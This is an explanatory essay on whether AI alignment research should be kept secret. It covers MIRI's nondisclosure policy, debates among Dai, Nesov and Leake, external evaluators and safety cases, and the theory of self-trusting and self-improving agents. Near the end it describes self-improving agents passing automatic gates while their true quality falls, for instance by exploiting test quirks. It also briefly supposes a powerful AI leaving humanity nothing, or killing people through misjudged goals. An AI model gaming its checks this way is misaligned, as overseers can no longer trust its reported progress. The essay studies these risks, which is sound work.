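In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made a much broader case for secrecy, arguing that almost any idea about AI could do harm if it spread and that researchers should share ideas only privately, with colleagues they trust. There was no good system for this yet, so Leake advised them to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

In Leake's view, a publication should be judged by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake believed that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, were attempting the easier task. Almost any published idea would therefore reach more people who could use it to increase capabilities than people who could use it for alignment. Leake added that alignment researchers might need outside ideas less,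 because the careful thinking that drew them to the problem would also help them find ideas for themselves. An aligned design is also fragile, so copying it with a few mistakes may produce an unaligned one.

Leake thought repeating an idea could do further harm even if it was already public. If 85% of the possible harm has happened, more attention could raise the figure to 87%.

Many people who replied questioned how much unsafe projects would gain from publication. Several with experience of machine learning said that it is hard to find an idea that improves capabilities much, and harder to persuade anyone to use it. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, so their researchers tend to ignore a new one without strong experimental evidence. By this reasoning, they would pay little attention to a theorem published without experiments.

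Another respondent argued that the imbalance between capabilities and safety research counted against Leake, estimating that more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would increase the effort there by less than 10%, and the accidental help from safety papers should be smaller than that. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, the loss would far outweigh the benefit of keeping ideas from capabilities researchers.

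Leake answered that some safety research has an unusually large effect, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In Leake's view, this method let OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a generally useful product. The respondent doubted that safety research had made so much difference. Even if Leake is right, this is a training method that a company can apply directly to a product. The example is a good reason to be careful with capability methods that come out of safety research, but it gives little reason to be careful with theorems.

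Leake largely agreed about theory. When someone asked which kinds of alignment research were good to publish, Leake named decision theory and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and so must reason about themselves. Leake thought some of this work might still backfire, and another reader suspected that a practical theory of embedded agency would be harmful. Even so, Leake's broad call for secrecy made an exception for the subject that had worried Dai.

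One supporter of secrecy declined to name papers that should have stayed private, because naming them would draw attention to them. A critic thought a few clear examples would prevent more harm than they caused, and suggested that a trusted third party could check any that were too dangerous to publish. Without published examples or a third-party check, outsiders can't tell how often safety research has helped an unsafe project.

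### Does secrecy hide a lack of results?

An organisation can also use dangerous knowledge as an excuse for having nothing to show. In about 2013, soon after an article appeared about scientists who had worried about the consequences of their discoveries, a critic accused the institute of using "secret dangerous knowledge" to explain away its conspicuous lack of published research. A defender replied that the article had described many ways to act responsibly. Some of the scientists had hidden or destroyed their work, but others had campaigned against particular weapons, called for temporary moratoriums or helped to write guidelines. This was a fair defence of the article, but it did not answer the charge against the institute.

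Outsiders have no good way to settle such a charge while a group keeps its work secret. The group will publish very little whether or not it has made an important discovery, so its silence is not evidence either way. Donors must rely on the group's reputation and on what it says about itself. Even an honest group may misjudge its progress, since few outsiders know enough about its work to object.

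In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on MIRI's team expected its new research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI still saw "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back.

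This candour counts against the idea that MIRI was using secrecy to fake success. It also suggests that the critic's underlying suspicion was reasonable, since several years of private work had produced much less than MIRI hoped. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Outsiders could do little to help answer that because MIRI had withheld the technical details.

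### What MIRI kept private and what came of it

MIRI's failed project was only partly safety theory in the sense of general results about safe AI. MIRI was also writing software to test ideas it hoped would lead to an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters. The alternative was meant to be as widely applicable but easier to understand and direct. If it had worked, it might have been valuable to an unsafe project, so MIRI had a stronger reason to keep it private than it would have had for an abstract theorem.

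MIRI continued to publish some theory, although it warned that its public work was not representative of all its research. In 2020 it highlighted two examples. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners who may not have considered the true explanation of what they observe. MIRI also expanded a long public introduction to embedded agency. Soares had mentioned a solution to one of MIRI's older problems about self-modifying agents, but the paper on it had not yet appeared.

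The difficulties with hiring and funding that Soares had conceded did not turn out to be serious. MIRI had planned to hire about ten researchers in the two years after 2017, and by December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other supporters, and MIRI (2025) said that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. The loss of outside feedback is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which mistakes a reader might have caught.

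Ambitious theoretical projects often fail even when the work is published, and MIRI was no more hopeful about most of the published alternatives, so it would be unfair to blame the failure on secrecy. Still, the policy has no known successes, either a private result that made an AI safer or a dangerous one that secrecy kept from an unsafe project. The second kind would be hard for outsiders to see even if it had happened.

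MIRI then changed its mission. According to Bourgon, by then its chief executive, MIRI had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and had become more hopeful about persuading governments. Its top priorities were now policy and public communication. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it would continue to support some technical research. In its communications strategy that year, it stated its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One staff member disagreed in Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term.

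MIRI's new mission depends on public argument, whereas in 2018 Soares stressed that its research was not a form of outreach. Bourgon planned to expand the research team so that it could communicate its results better. Neither his update nor MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal announced an end to nondisclosure, but there was now less research for the policy to cover. MIRI projected that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, including about $2.3 million on research. The research category included most of its governance work, and MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research as "a small amount".

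MIRI's supporters have backed the change. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) described the fundraiser as the most successful in the institute's history and said that it and further donations had roughly tripled the institute's reserves. That year MIRI also launched AI StopWatch, a public channel for AI news and analysis.

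## Positions between: publish early, close later, or share with a few

MIRI never made all its research private, and few people in the dispute wanted to publish everything or nothing. The disagreement was mostly about when open work should stop and who should see the results after that.

### Nesov's case for starting in the open

In the 2012 discussion with Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov defended publishing first and closing later. He thought an open effort was more likely to develop the theory quickly, and that a project closed from the start would probably never get going. But openness looked clearly bad to him near the end, when a team might be close to building an AI. He thought there had to be a best time to stop encouraging open work, and that it had not yet come because the theory barely existed.

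He expected the open period to help the closed project that followed. Researchers would learn enough to tell when they understood what a closed team should do. They would also build enough background theory to attract "young Conways", mathematicians as talented as John Conway. Such people have other good careers open to them and would need a convincing reason to work on a secret project.

Nesov accepted that open research might raise the risk of an unsafe AI within any given number of years. He cared more about the risk that nobody would ever build a Friendly AI. Speaking from memory, he put that second risk at about 95% if people worked on the theory before whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software) arrived, and 97% if they didn't.

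On these figures, early research would raise the chance of success from 3% to 5%, a two-thirds increase, though the risk of failure would barely change. Nesov did not explain how he reached either number, and a guess of 95% could easily be wrong by more than the 2 points between it and 97%.

His distinction between the two risks is useful even without the numbers. Suppose an unsafe AI is almost certain to arrive eventually unless someone solves the safety problem. If research brought the danger forward by five years, people would lose those years, which is a serious loss. The research might still be worth doing if it offered the only real chance of avoiding the same disaster later.

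### Why Dai would have stopped sooner

Dai thought research gathered momentum and led people from safe problems to dangerous ones, so he doubted that the institute could wait for the best moment and then stop. He thought the right date for closing depended on how large the open research community had grown, how strongly the dangerous problems attracted its members and how much influence the institute had over them. He first wrote that the state of the theory had little to do with the date, then corrected himself and called it "one consideration among many". Nesov still thought it mattered a great deal how much theory the closed project could expect to inherit.

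These considerations can lead to incompatible dates for ending open publication. Suppose the theory needs another six years of open work before a closed team can use it. Suppose also that the field starts with ten researchers and doubles every two years, and that the institute can persuade people to stop publishing only while there are forty or fewer. The field would reach forty after four years, so the institute would have to act by then, two years before Nesov's best moment, and the closed team would start with an unfinished theory.

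Dai also questioned whether the closed project should happen at all. Nesov's plan assumed that people as they are now would eventually try to build a Friendly AI. Dai thought it might be better to develop whole brain emulation or make humans more intelligent first, and then return to the problem. Open research could spoil Dai's alternative by making an unsafe AI more likely to come first.

Nesov agreed that it would be better to sacrifice an early attempt with only a tiny chance of success if a later one had a reasonable chance. But he expected the later attempt to have a tiny chance too. The risk of unsafe AI would keep growing in the meantime, and whoever won the race to emulation might use the advantage to build an unsafe AI very quickly.

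How much Dai's objection matters depends on those later odds. Suppose open research adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of success, before we count any damage to later attempts. It would then do harm overall only if it lowered the later attempts' chance of working by more than 2 points, which is two-thirds of a 3% chance but only a fifteenth of a 30% chance. Nesov and Dai could therefore agree on how much open research helps unsafe projects and still reach opposite conclusions.

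Nesov preferred to put off the decision for as long as waiting did little harm. He couldn't rule out a method of defining human preferences that was simple enough to use before emulation arrived, and he saw decision theory as a way to find out whether one existed. Even a negative result might be useful as an argument to put to whoever held power during the emulation race. Waiting is a reasonable response to uncertainty if the option to stop remains open, but Dai argued that momentum might remove that option.

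Another participant wanted all the research to stop until Dai and anyone else with reservations agreed it should continue. This person thought long-term effects were too hard to predict to justify more predictable short-term losses, and admitted to writing from strong emotion. The proposal would give a veto to anyone with doubts, including people whose doubts were mistaken.

A defender of the institute's secrecy gave a different reason for closing early. This person wrote that nothing the institute knew was about to become dangerous, but that it wanted Friendly AI projects to build up a long-term advantage over other AGI projects, which they could not do if they shared every result that was still harmless. This is a good objection to Nesov's plan if the group that holds the theory builds an AI or gives the theory to someone who will. The objection is much weaker if the group is unlikely to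 be ahead, as Muehlhauser conceded to Joshua Fox in 2013.

### Openness that a developer can reverse

Bostrom reached a version of Nesov's position by considering the race between developers. He worried that open science and code would make the race closer, but this concern applies less while advanced AI is far off, because information published today would probably have spread before the final stage anyway.

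Suppose rivals would rediscover a theorem within ten years. Publishing it fifteen years before the final stage of the race would give them no extra help at that stage, but publishing it three years before could give them a result they would otherwise lack. A project might therefore get the benefits of openness early on and switch to secrecy later. Bostrom thought that even people who opposed openness in the late stages might favour it in the early ones.

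He added that starting in the open has a drawback if it is easier to go from closed to open than the other way. For theorems, it is much easier. A group can later publish a proof it kept private, but once other people have read a proof, the group can't withdraw it and can only stop publishing new ones.

Planning to publish early and close later also weakens the hope that openness will spread power. Bostrom pointed out that a developer's openness today is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI if it can reverse its policy.

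He also described how openness might become hard to reverse, either because a culture of sharing takes hold or because developers make commitments they can't easily escape. This would keep the race close, but it could also make it less dangerous, because a developer who expects to share in the benefits even after losing has less reason to put speed before safety. This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish early and close later, since a promise to share reassures rivals only if it is hard to break, and the plan requires the developer to be able to stop sharing.

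The problem is less serious for safety theory than for the benefits of AI, because readers keep a published theorem whatever its authors do next. But a group that stops publishing could still hurt researchers who were relying on its future papers. A small team might drop its own work on self-modifying agents because it expects a larger group to publish a solution, then lose several years when that group stops publishing.

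OpenAI is an example of such a change. Bostrom wrote that the organisation had openness built into its brand. By 2018, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), its charter said the organisation expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but also that sharing safety research would become more important. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses.

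OpenAI had at least warned that it would publish less, so rivals and collaborators could plan for this. The warning also confirmed Bostrom's point, because anyone who had taken the founders' enthusiasm for openness as a lasting promise was proved wrong within about three years. When MIRI announced its own policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios it was useful for a research organisation to do this because others could learn from the consequences.

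### Choosing what to release, and to whom

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treated what to release, when to release it and who receives it as separate decisions. They observed that AI researchers were already making these choices, often for practical or commercial reasons. Few published complete working systems, and many papers lacked the code, data or other details needed to repeat the work easily.

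Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that people who argue about openness often disagree about whether restrictions work. A sceptic may expect another group to make and release the same discovery anyway. A supporter may answer that even a delay is useful. In computer security, for example, researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public, so the company has time to fix it.

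The comparison is less helpful for safety theory, because no software update can stop unsafe projects from learning from a theorem. A delay would help mainly if careful builders received the theorem privately and used the extra time to apply it.

MIRI's 2018 policy allowed this kind of private sharing. MIRI wanted to be able to choose, for each finding, whether to share it with the general public, other closed safety groups, or groups strongly committed to security and the common good. Soares was willing to share even half-formed ideas with a project that met high standards on security and the common good and was strongly interested in MIRI's sort of research. MIRI would therefore have to judge the recipients as well as the findings.

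The decision to publish logical induction shows how case-by-case review can work. Scott Garrabrant, who led the research, recalled that the team finished the core of the theory about six months before the final version. For much of that time, MIRI was unsure whether to publish it. The team was also tidying up the theory during those months, so the uncertainty probably didn't delay publication much.

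Publishing an occasional strong result can also help a secretive group show that it does good work. People discussing MIRI's funding later recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of its research until the logical induction paper appeared, and then made a substantial donation. For this reason, one of MIRI's supporters wanted it to write up a few clear results over the following years. But a funder who sees only the best results may overrate the rest.

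#### Exemptions for individual researchers

Evan Hubinger got an exemption from the nondisclosure policy when he joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI. He was working on inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained AI has the goal its training was meant to give it. Hubinger thought this work required collaboration with the wider machine-learning community, so he and MIRI agreed that it would remain public by default. He would still review each result for possible harm and publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk.

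This arrangement reversed the general policy for Hubinger, who needed a reason to withhold a result rather than a reason to publish it. Outsiders could therefore follow most of his work as it developed. They had to trust his judgement about what to leave out, but he understood the work best.

One person who replied to Hubinger's announcement thought exemptions didn't need much bureaucracy, and that a research programme should be public if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The same person warned that machine-learning researchers have strong social reasons to publish, and that many would call their work obviously safe without enough evidence. Agreement within a team is weak protection against this, because all its members may want to publish.

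Garrabrant, who led MIRI's Agent Foundations programme on the theory of reasoning and decision-making, continued to publish after 2018, though there is no public sign that he had an exemption like Hubinger's. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), more of its research stayed private that year than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI said in 2020 that most of the work outside its main project was also private by default.

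Garrabrant's forecasts of MIRI's progress in 2018 show what outsiders lose when a group publishes selectively. He predicted a score of 3, meaning modest progress, in both decision theory and the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it, but he gave the published work in these areas 2 and 1 respectively. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from slow research and how much from results MIRI had kept private. MIRI warned that the scores did not represent its view of its overall progress, and it made no new forecasts for 2019 because it could not easily predict what it would disclose.

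Some work on reflective decision-making was still published under selective release. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat published a solution to a version of the "tiling" problem, the question of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. His solution was for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. This was close to Dai's main worry in 2012, so MIRI evidently did not consider the whole subject too dangerous to publish.

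#### Private groups and outside institutions

A group can also publish its rules for secrecy while keeping the secrets. Conjecture, an AI company that worked on alignment, released its internal policy on information hazards, which include information that might bring AGI closer. It wanted to turn a long-running discussion into rules that organisations and individuals could follow, and it took comments from people at several other groups, including Hubinger and Yudkowsky. Outsiders can criticise such a policy, but they can't easily check whether the group has followed it, because the evidence is the information that the policy protects.

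People who join a private sharing group also become less free to speak to outsiders. One member of the online alignment community advised a friend not to accept secrets lightly, because the effort of guarding them can put a person off talking to outsiders at all. People who hold secrets may also be unable to explain the real reasons for their beliefs. If the best-informed critics all accept such limits, they will be missing from public debate about a safety theory.

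It matters who decides what stays secret. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed to biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by the danger they pose, and to computer security, where centres manage reports of sensitive flaws. They thought similar institutions could stop AI laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep research to themselves. Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral party might monitor several organisations, help them coordinate at important moments and perhaps settle disputes.

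In closed review, a chosen group of trusted people checks the work without releasing it to the public. These reviewers could come from outside the developer. For a formal guarantee, they could read the specification, follow the proof and test whether the assumptions describe the real system. Everyone else would learn only the verdict and whatever reasons the reviewers were free to give. This leaves open whether a small group finds errors as reliably as a large one, but an independent group at least has less reason than the developer to hope that the proof is right.

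Whittlestone and Ovadya also considered assessing the risk before research begins, as ethics boards do for experiments on people. This would avoid having to keep a dangerous result secret after finding it. Such an assessment is much harder for general theory than for a specific experiment, because nobody knows at the start what the theory will make possible.

### Who can check a laboratory's safety argument

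Large AI companies have usually decided for themselves whether to publish their research. Whittlestone and Ovadya quoted Google's 2019 policy, under which the company generally shared its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse. The review considered the likely benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and what Google could do to reduce the risk. Outsiders see the papers that pass such a review, but they don't normally learn which papers failed, or whether the company was more worried about safety or about its competitors.

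More recent proposals concern access to safety cases as well as research papers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it could include a formal guarantee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that a company might keep the first AGI secret for months. A few dozen people would then have to decide whether it was trustworthy, and they would have strong motives to believe that they had not been taking huge risks.

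Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their safety cases and reveal what their internal systems could do. He also wanted them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. These researchers could study alignment and look for ways to make the models misbehave. They could test a company's claims directly, while someone who had read only the safety case could only look for gaps in its reasoning.

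One critic thought this much openness would greatly help rival companies, because they would learn which lines of research worked, find it easier to raise money and perhaps train their own models on answers from the leading company's model. A defender replied that the critic should consider a rule that applied to every company. On that view, a larger lead is valuable only if the leading company would use it to spend more on safety.

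Kokotajlo also thought that publishing a safety case would do little to help a foreign rival, which could probably learn more by spying. He noted that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the United States Congress did. Keeping a safety case secret would prevent the people best placed to correct it from seeing it, while a determined rival could still get the technology. His argument is less persuasive for a small unsafe project with no spies, particularly if a convincing safety case has to describe the system in detail.

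In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a narrower form of access, in which evaluators from outside organisations would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could check whether the running system matches the model in a published proof, something other outsiders have to take on trust. The public would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed to report. If a company could stop them from describing a flaw, the public might know that a review took place but not what it found.

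Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety procedures without judging whether the argument behind them was sound. An audit of a formal guarantee would be much more useful if it included the specification and the assumptions of the proof.

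Both arrangements are voluntary, so Bostrom's warning about reversible openness applies to them too. A company in a close race might have the most to gain from restricting its evaluators or auditors just when an outside check is most needed.

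## Would a theory of reflective decision-making help someone build dangerous AI?

Keeping a theory from outside readers has drawbacks, and it is justified only if an unsafe project could use the theory. Wei Dai feared in 2012 that decision theory would help the builders of unsafe AI. Tamsin Leake, who opposed nearly all publication in 2024, still thought decision theory was good to publish. Who was right depends on what the theory contains and whether a dangerous AI would need it.

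### Löb's theorem and the limits of self-trust

An AI that can write software might build a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Researchers call this "tiling", after tiles laid in a repeating pattern. According to the online forum LessWrong's entry on *tiling agents*, it is difficult for the first agent to trust all the later ones to keep similar goals. If the agents share the same axioms, the natural basis for trust would be a proof that all of a later agent's conclusions are true. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 makes such a proof very hard to get.

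A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. If a formal system T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can express claims about its own proofs. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states in symbols, is that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X. Anyone who trusts T will believe the quoted sentence for every X, but T can prove it only when it can also prove X.

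The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then X is true".

1. T can work out what would follow if it proved S. It would have a proof of S, and it could also prove that this proof exists. Together these give a proof of X. So T proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
2. Now assume that T also proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Combining this with the first step, T proves "if T proves S, then X is true".
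3. That sentence is S, so T has proved S, and it can prove that it has done so.
4. From the second and third steps, T proves X.

The argument works for any X, including "0 = 1", so a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem and become inconsistent once they can form sentences like S.

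In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In a simple version, an agent, A, acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. A wants to build a faster successor, B, that follows the same rule, also using T. A can't list B's future actions because B will find proofs that A hasn't found, so A needs a general proof that everything B does will be safe.

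A can see from B's code that B acts only on proofs in T. But A still has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can make that inference in T only for actions that T can prove safe, and A would have to find those proofs one by one. A would then be doing B's thinking in advance, which leaves little reason to build B.

A could instead give B a weaker system. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on up to T10. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, which can approve one that uses T8. The eleventh agent has only T0 and cannot approve a successor this way. Hibbard described the general result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An agent can prove that its successor's system is consistent only if that system is weaker, so each generation can prove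 less than the one before.

Theorists have avoided the obstacle in restricted cases. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver considered an agent that may think but not act. It helps the original agent prove theorems, while the original agent makes all the decisions, which reduces the problem to one Weaver could already handle. For a machine that edits itself, the restriction could mean not changing some parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two new logics that avoid the obstacle, and Sam Eisenstat's 2018 result covers agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

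One reader of the tiling paper suggested a cruder workaround, in which A need only check that B keeps the same rule about proofs, without proving that the rule is reliable. The agents could then never improve the logic they share. A careful designer might dislike relying on a rule that nobody has justified, but a careless one would probably not notice that the justification is missing.

### Choosing alongside a copy

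Decision theory deals with a related problem, which is how an agent should choose when someone else is reasoning in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, described an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. The agent's payoffs are:

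| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent should consider what her act will cause. Her choice can't affect her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each.

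An agent who follows functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that her twin is also computing. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the agent and her twin to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum. The agent therefore considers only two outcomes. She gets $1,000,000 if the function's output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect", so she cooperates.

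Evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, also recommends cooperating here, because learning that she had cooperated would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it made bad recommendations in other cases. In one of their examples, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent who enjoys smoking gives it up because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion is not computing her decision.

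The twin does not have to be an exact copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so that if one cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.8. If a match is equally likely when she defects, a functional agent facing the payoffs above would expect $800,000 from cooperating and $201,000 from defecting. She would cooperate as long as the chance of a match was above about 50.05%. She would defect against a causal agent, because its decision does not depend on hers.

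The theory therefore doesn't make an agent kind. A powerful AI that used it would cooperate only when doing so got it more of what it wanted, and people who cannot predict or copy its reasoning may have nothing to offer in return. It may then have no reason to leave humanity a share of the universe, as some people have hoped it would out of a spirit of cooperation.

In the closely related updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that choosing a whole policy is not enough to make twins cooperate, because in an ordinary physical model one twin's policy has no effect on the other's. The agent also needs a model in which its twin's policy follows logically from its own. Building such models in general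 would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. Without one, a programmer who wanted to add functional decision theory to an AI would have to specify by hand which other systems were relevantly similar to the AI.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent often has to act on mathematical claims that it hasn't had time to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its criterion requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. A trader could exploit any simple pattern that the prices kept missing, so the algorithm has to learn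 such patterns, often long before it can prove the statements. For example, if the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm will learn to give a 10% probability to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

The algorithm can also reason about itself. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the work, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that such reasoners come to trust their own reasoning strongly. They avoid Löb's obstacle because this trust is probabilistic. A reasoner that starts from the axioms of arithmetic becomes almost certain that no contradiction will turn up within any computable length of proof, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and does not make decisions, and its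 guarantees apply only in the long run.

### The 2012 exchange about reflection

These theories could help an unsafe project most directly by making possible an AI that would not otherwise work. Commenters argued about this in 2012 on *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, an online post that criticised the pursuit of Friendly AI. One had started to suspect that AGI might need insights about reflection "in order to be truly dangerous", and wrote that, if so, the Singularity Institute's support for decision theory might make it one of the most dangerous institutions around.

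Another commenter replied that a chess computer wins without reflection, and that an AGI could likewise model causes and effects in the world without it. To predict people, who do reflect, an AI might have to reason about reasoning, which in principle could go on forever. But any real machine has limited computing power and needs rules of thumb for abandoning a task that takes too long. The AI could also form a partial model of itself the way it models everything else, by studying causes and effects in the machinery around it, so its programmers would not need to give it a special way of representing itself. And an AI with enough of a head start might not need to understand people at all.

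This reply is persuasive about partial self-models. A robot doesn't need a theory of self-reference to learn that it stops moving when its battery runs down. The chess comparison is weaker, because a chess program plays within fixed rules and does not rewrite itself.

The chess example in the original post did involve rewriting. The post's author, a game developer, argued that a chess program would break itself if one of its legal moves changed the function it used to evaluate positions. A theorem prover that could edit its own axioms would do the same. If most AIs would ruin their own goals in this way, a theory that prevented it might be what a dangerous AI lacked.

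The chess program will break itself if it uses the changed evaluation function to judge the result of a change, because it will then choose a function that gives every position the highest score. If it uses the original function, it can predict that the change would make it play badly, and it will leave the function alone. A programmer can make this small repair without Löb's theorem. The repair would be harder in a system that had learned its goals through training, because nobody could identify the function that needed protecting.

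The first commenter agreed that the reply described the most likely future, but thought people would lose in that future anyway. The commenter therefore thought it more useful to concentrate on worlds where the usual methods of universities and companies failed to produce AGI, and where the institute's theory might supply what was missing. This is a reasonable way to decide where to spend effort. But by this argument the theory is dangerous only if ordinary methods fail, which looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 2012.

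When Nate Soares announced MIRI's nondisclosure policy in 2018, he wrote that people could reach AGI without coherent versions of concepts like optimisation. Evolution had produced general intelligence through trial and selection, without such concepts, and he thought gradient descent and similar techniques might do the same. He wanted the concepts so that developers could aim such an AI at a chosen task. If he was right, a theory of reflective decision-making matters more to careful builders than to careless ones, who could build a powerful AI without it.

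### How self-improving systems work in practice

AI researchers have since built systems that modify themselves, and the published ones partly show what this requires. An older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe their system as an approximation of this ideal, but it uses experiments instead of proofs. It belongs to a family of coding agents that edit their own software. Each edit produces a new version, the versions form a branching tree, and a search procedure decides which branches to extend.

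Earlier systems of this kind favoured versions that scored well on software engineering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score did not reliably predict how much further it could improve itself. They proposed a measure inspired by the biological clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. The tiling theorists had also wanted to judge an agent by its successors, but by whether they would keep the same goals rather than by how well they performed on a benchmark.

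*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in many recent AI systems. An agent proposes a change to its code, prompts or learned parameters, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a model trained to score the results. The paper proves that no such gate can be perfect, even for a very simple standard of improvement. For any gate that always reaches a decision, someone can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So the gate must either accept some change that is not an improvement or reject one that is.

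Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof uses classical tools from the theory of computation. They also extended it to gates that make random choices and to procedures that need to find only one good change among many. An unsafe project doesn't need a perfect gate, so this result wouldn't stop it. It can accept some bad changes, reject some good ones and still make progress. The theorem also limits what a future theory of self-trust could offer, since no automatic judge of self-improvement can always avoid both kinds of mistake.

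Hibbard had already doubted that proof would give an agent much advantage in the outside world. To prove something about its surroundings, an agent must assume that its memory is accurate and that different environments have particular probabilities. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so he thought an agent's proofs about its environment were no more reliable than statistical calculations. If he was right, a builder who replaces proofs with tests gives up less than the early literature suggested.

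AI companies keep many details of their systems private, so it is hard to tell whether any frontier system uses Löb-safe logic, functional decision theory or logical induction. But the published self-improving systems show that a developer can make considerable progress with training and tests.

A coding agent can improve its own software without proving anything about its successor, by using tests to choose which versions to keep. This kind of self-improvement has begun even though the general problem of self-trust remains unsolved. That counts against the 2012 suspicion, though not decisively, because an agent that edits its own code is much more limited than the AGI the commenter had in mind.

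### Keeping the wrong goals fixed

An unsafe project that already has a powerful AI might use the theory to stop the AI's goals from changing. The tests such projects rely on don't rule out such changes. Moser and colleagues showed that a gate for updates can work well by its own measure if it limits the number of candidates and how long each one runs. But they also constructed a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, a coding agent might get better at exploiting quirks in its tests while the software it writes for customers gets worse.

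A theory that prevented this drift would preserve whatever goals the AI started with, including bad ones. The 2012 post argued that an AI with nearly the right goals could be worse than one whose builders had ignored friendliness. Its example was an AI that loved humanity and tried to end human suffering by creating a virus that made people blissfully happy until they died. One commenter thought people were far more likely to build an AI that simply killed everyone than to come so close to the right goals.

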